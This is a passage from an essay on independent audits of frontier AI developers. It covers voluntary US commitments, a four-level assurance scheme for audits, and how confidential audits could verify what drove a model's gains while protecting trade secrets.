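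In the United States, companies also agreed to independent audits in a voluntary accord with the White House in September (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic set a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also promised internal controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

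Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments Stan lists concerns the sources of a model's capabilities. An auditor could ask for the relevant records, but those commitments would not require OpenAI to provide them.

The most detailed proposal for such audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with deeper access and more confidence at each step:

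| Level | Access that bears on training | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Statements from the company about its training | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs and data, and records of how the company allocates compute | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Training data, detailed logs and compute accounts backed by proofs of training | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
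| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-2 is the first level that would help much with checking credit. An auditor could compare the compute records with OpenAI's public statements and look for cherry-picked results. But an auditor at this level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, and couldn't rule out undisclosed training runs. AAL-3 should reveal any major ones.

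Brundage and colleagues limit these audits to safety and security claims. The methods they list for each level don't include rerunning an old recipe, so an auditor who followed only these methods would have many of the right records but no estimate of the recipe's gain. OpenAI's claims about alignment come closest to fitting the audits' scope. An auditor could check whether Astra behaves better than Sol, and might examine the training changes that OpenAI credits for this. But a safety auditor could stop after establishing that the model was safe, without investigating which research had made it so.

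### Secrecy, and audits that publish only a conclusion

Developers have two good reasons to keep these records secret. The first is competition. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to reveal training records, including weights. A full set of ablations would be especially valuable to a rival because it shows which ideas work and which to avoid. A company that had spent billions on experiments would give away much of what it had learned by releasing them.

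The second is security. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them because the model can carry out cyberattacks. Sending copies to an auditor would give thieves another place to steal them from.

These arguments are strong against publication but weaker against a confidential audit. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with legal penalties for leaks. Auditors can also divide the work so that none of them sees everything. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only hashes of the data and weights at first, then supplying the data and weights themselves on an isolated computing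 cluster that both sides trust.

Some of the technology exists in an early form. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that uses secure areas of Nvidia chips to protect both the model and the evaluator's tests. So far they have used it only on small models that aren't in commercial use.

The auditor could then give the full report to the company's board and publish a redacted version. For Astra, the published conclusion might read: "We reran Sol's recipe at three scales. Changes other than training compute account for 60–75% of the improvement." Outsiders would learn far more from this than from "years of research", and competitors would learn very little. If the published version added that most of the gain came from a new data filter, competitors would know which experiment to try first, so there is a good case for publishing the overall share and keeping the breakdown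 confidential.

Readers would have to trust the auditor instead of OpenAI. That is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and independent, which is harder to ensure when the audited company chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and, at AAL-3 and above, to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. They also say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Outsiders can't fairly draw one from OpenAI's public silence about Astra's training, because that silence is not a refusal to give an auditor access.
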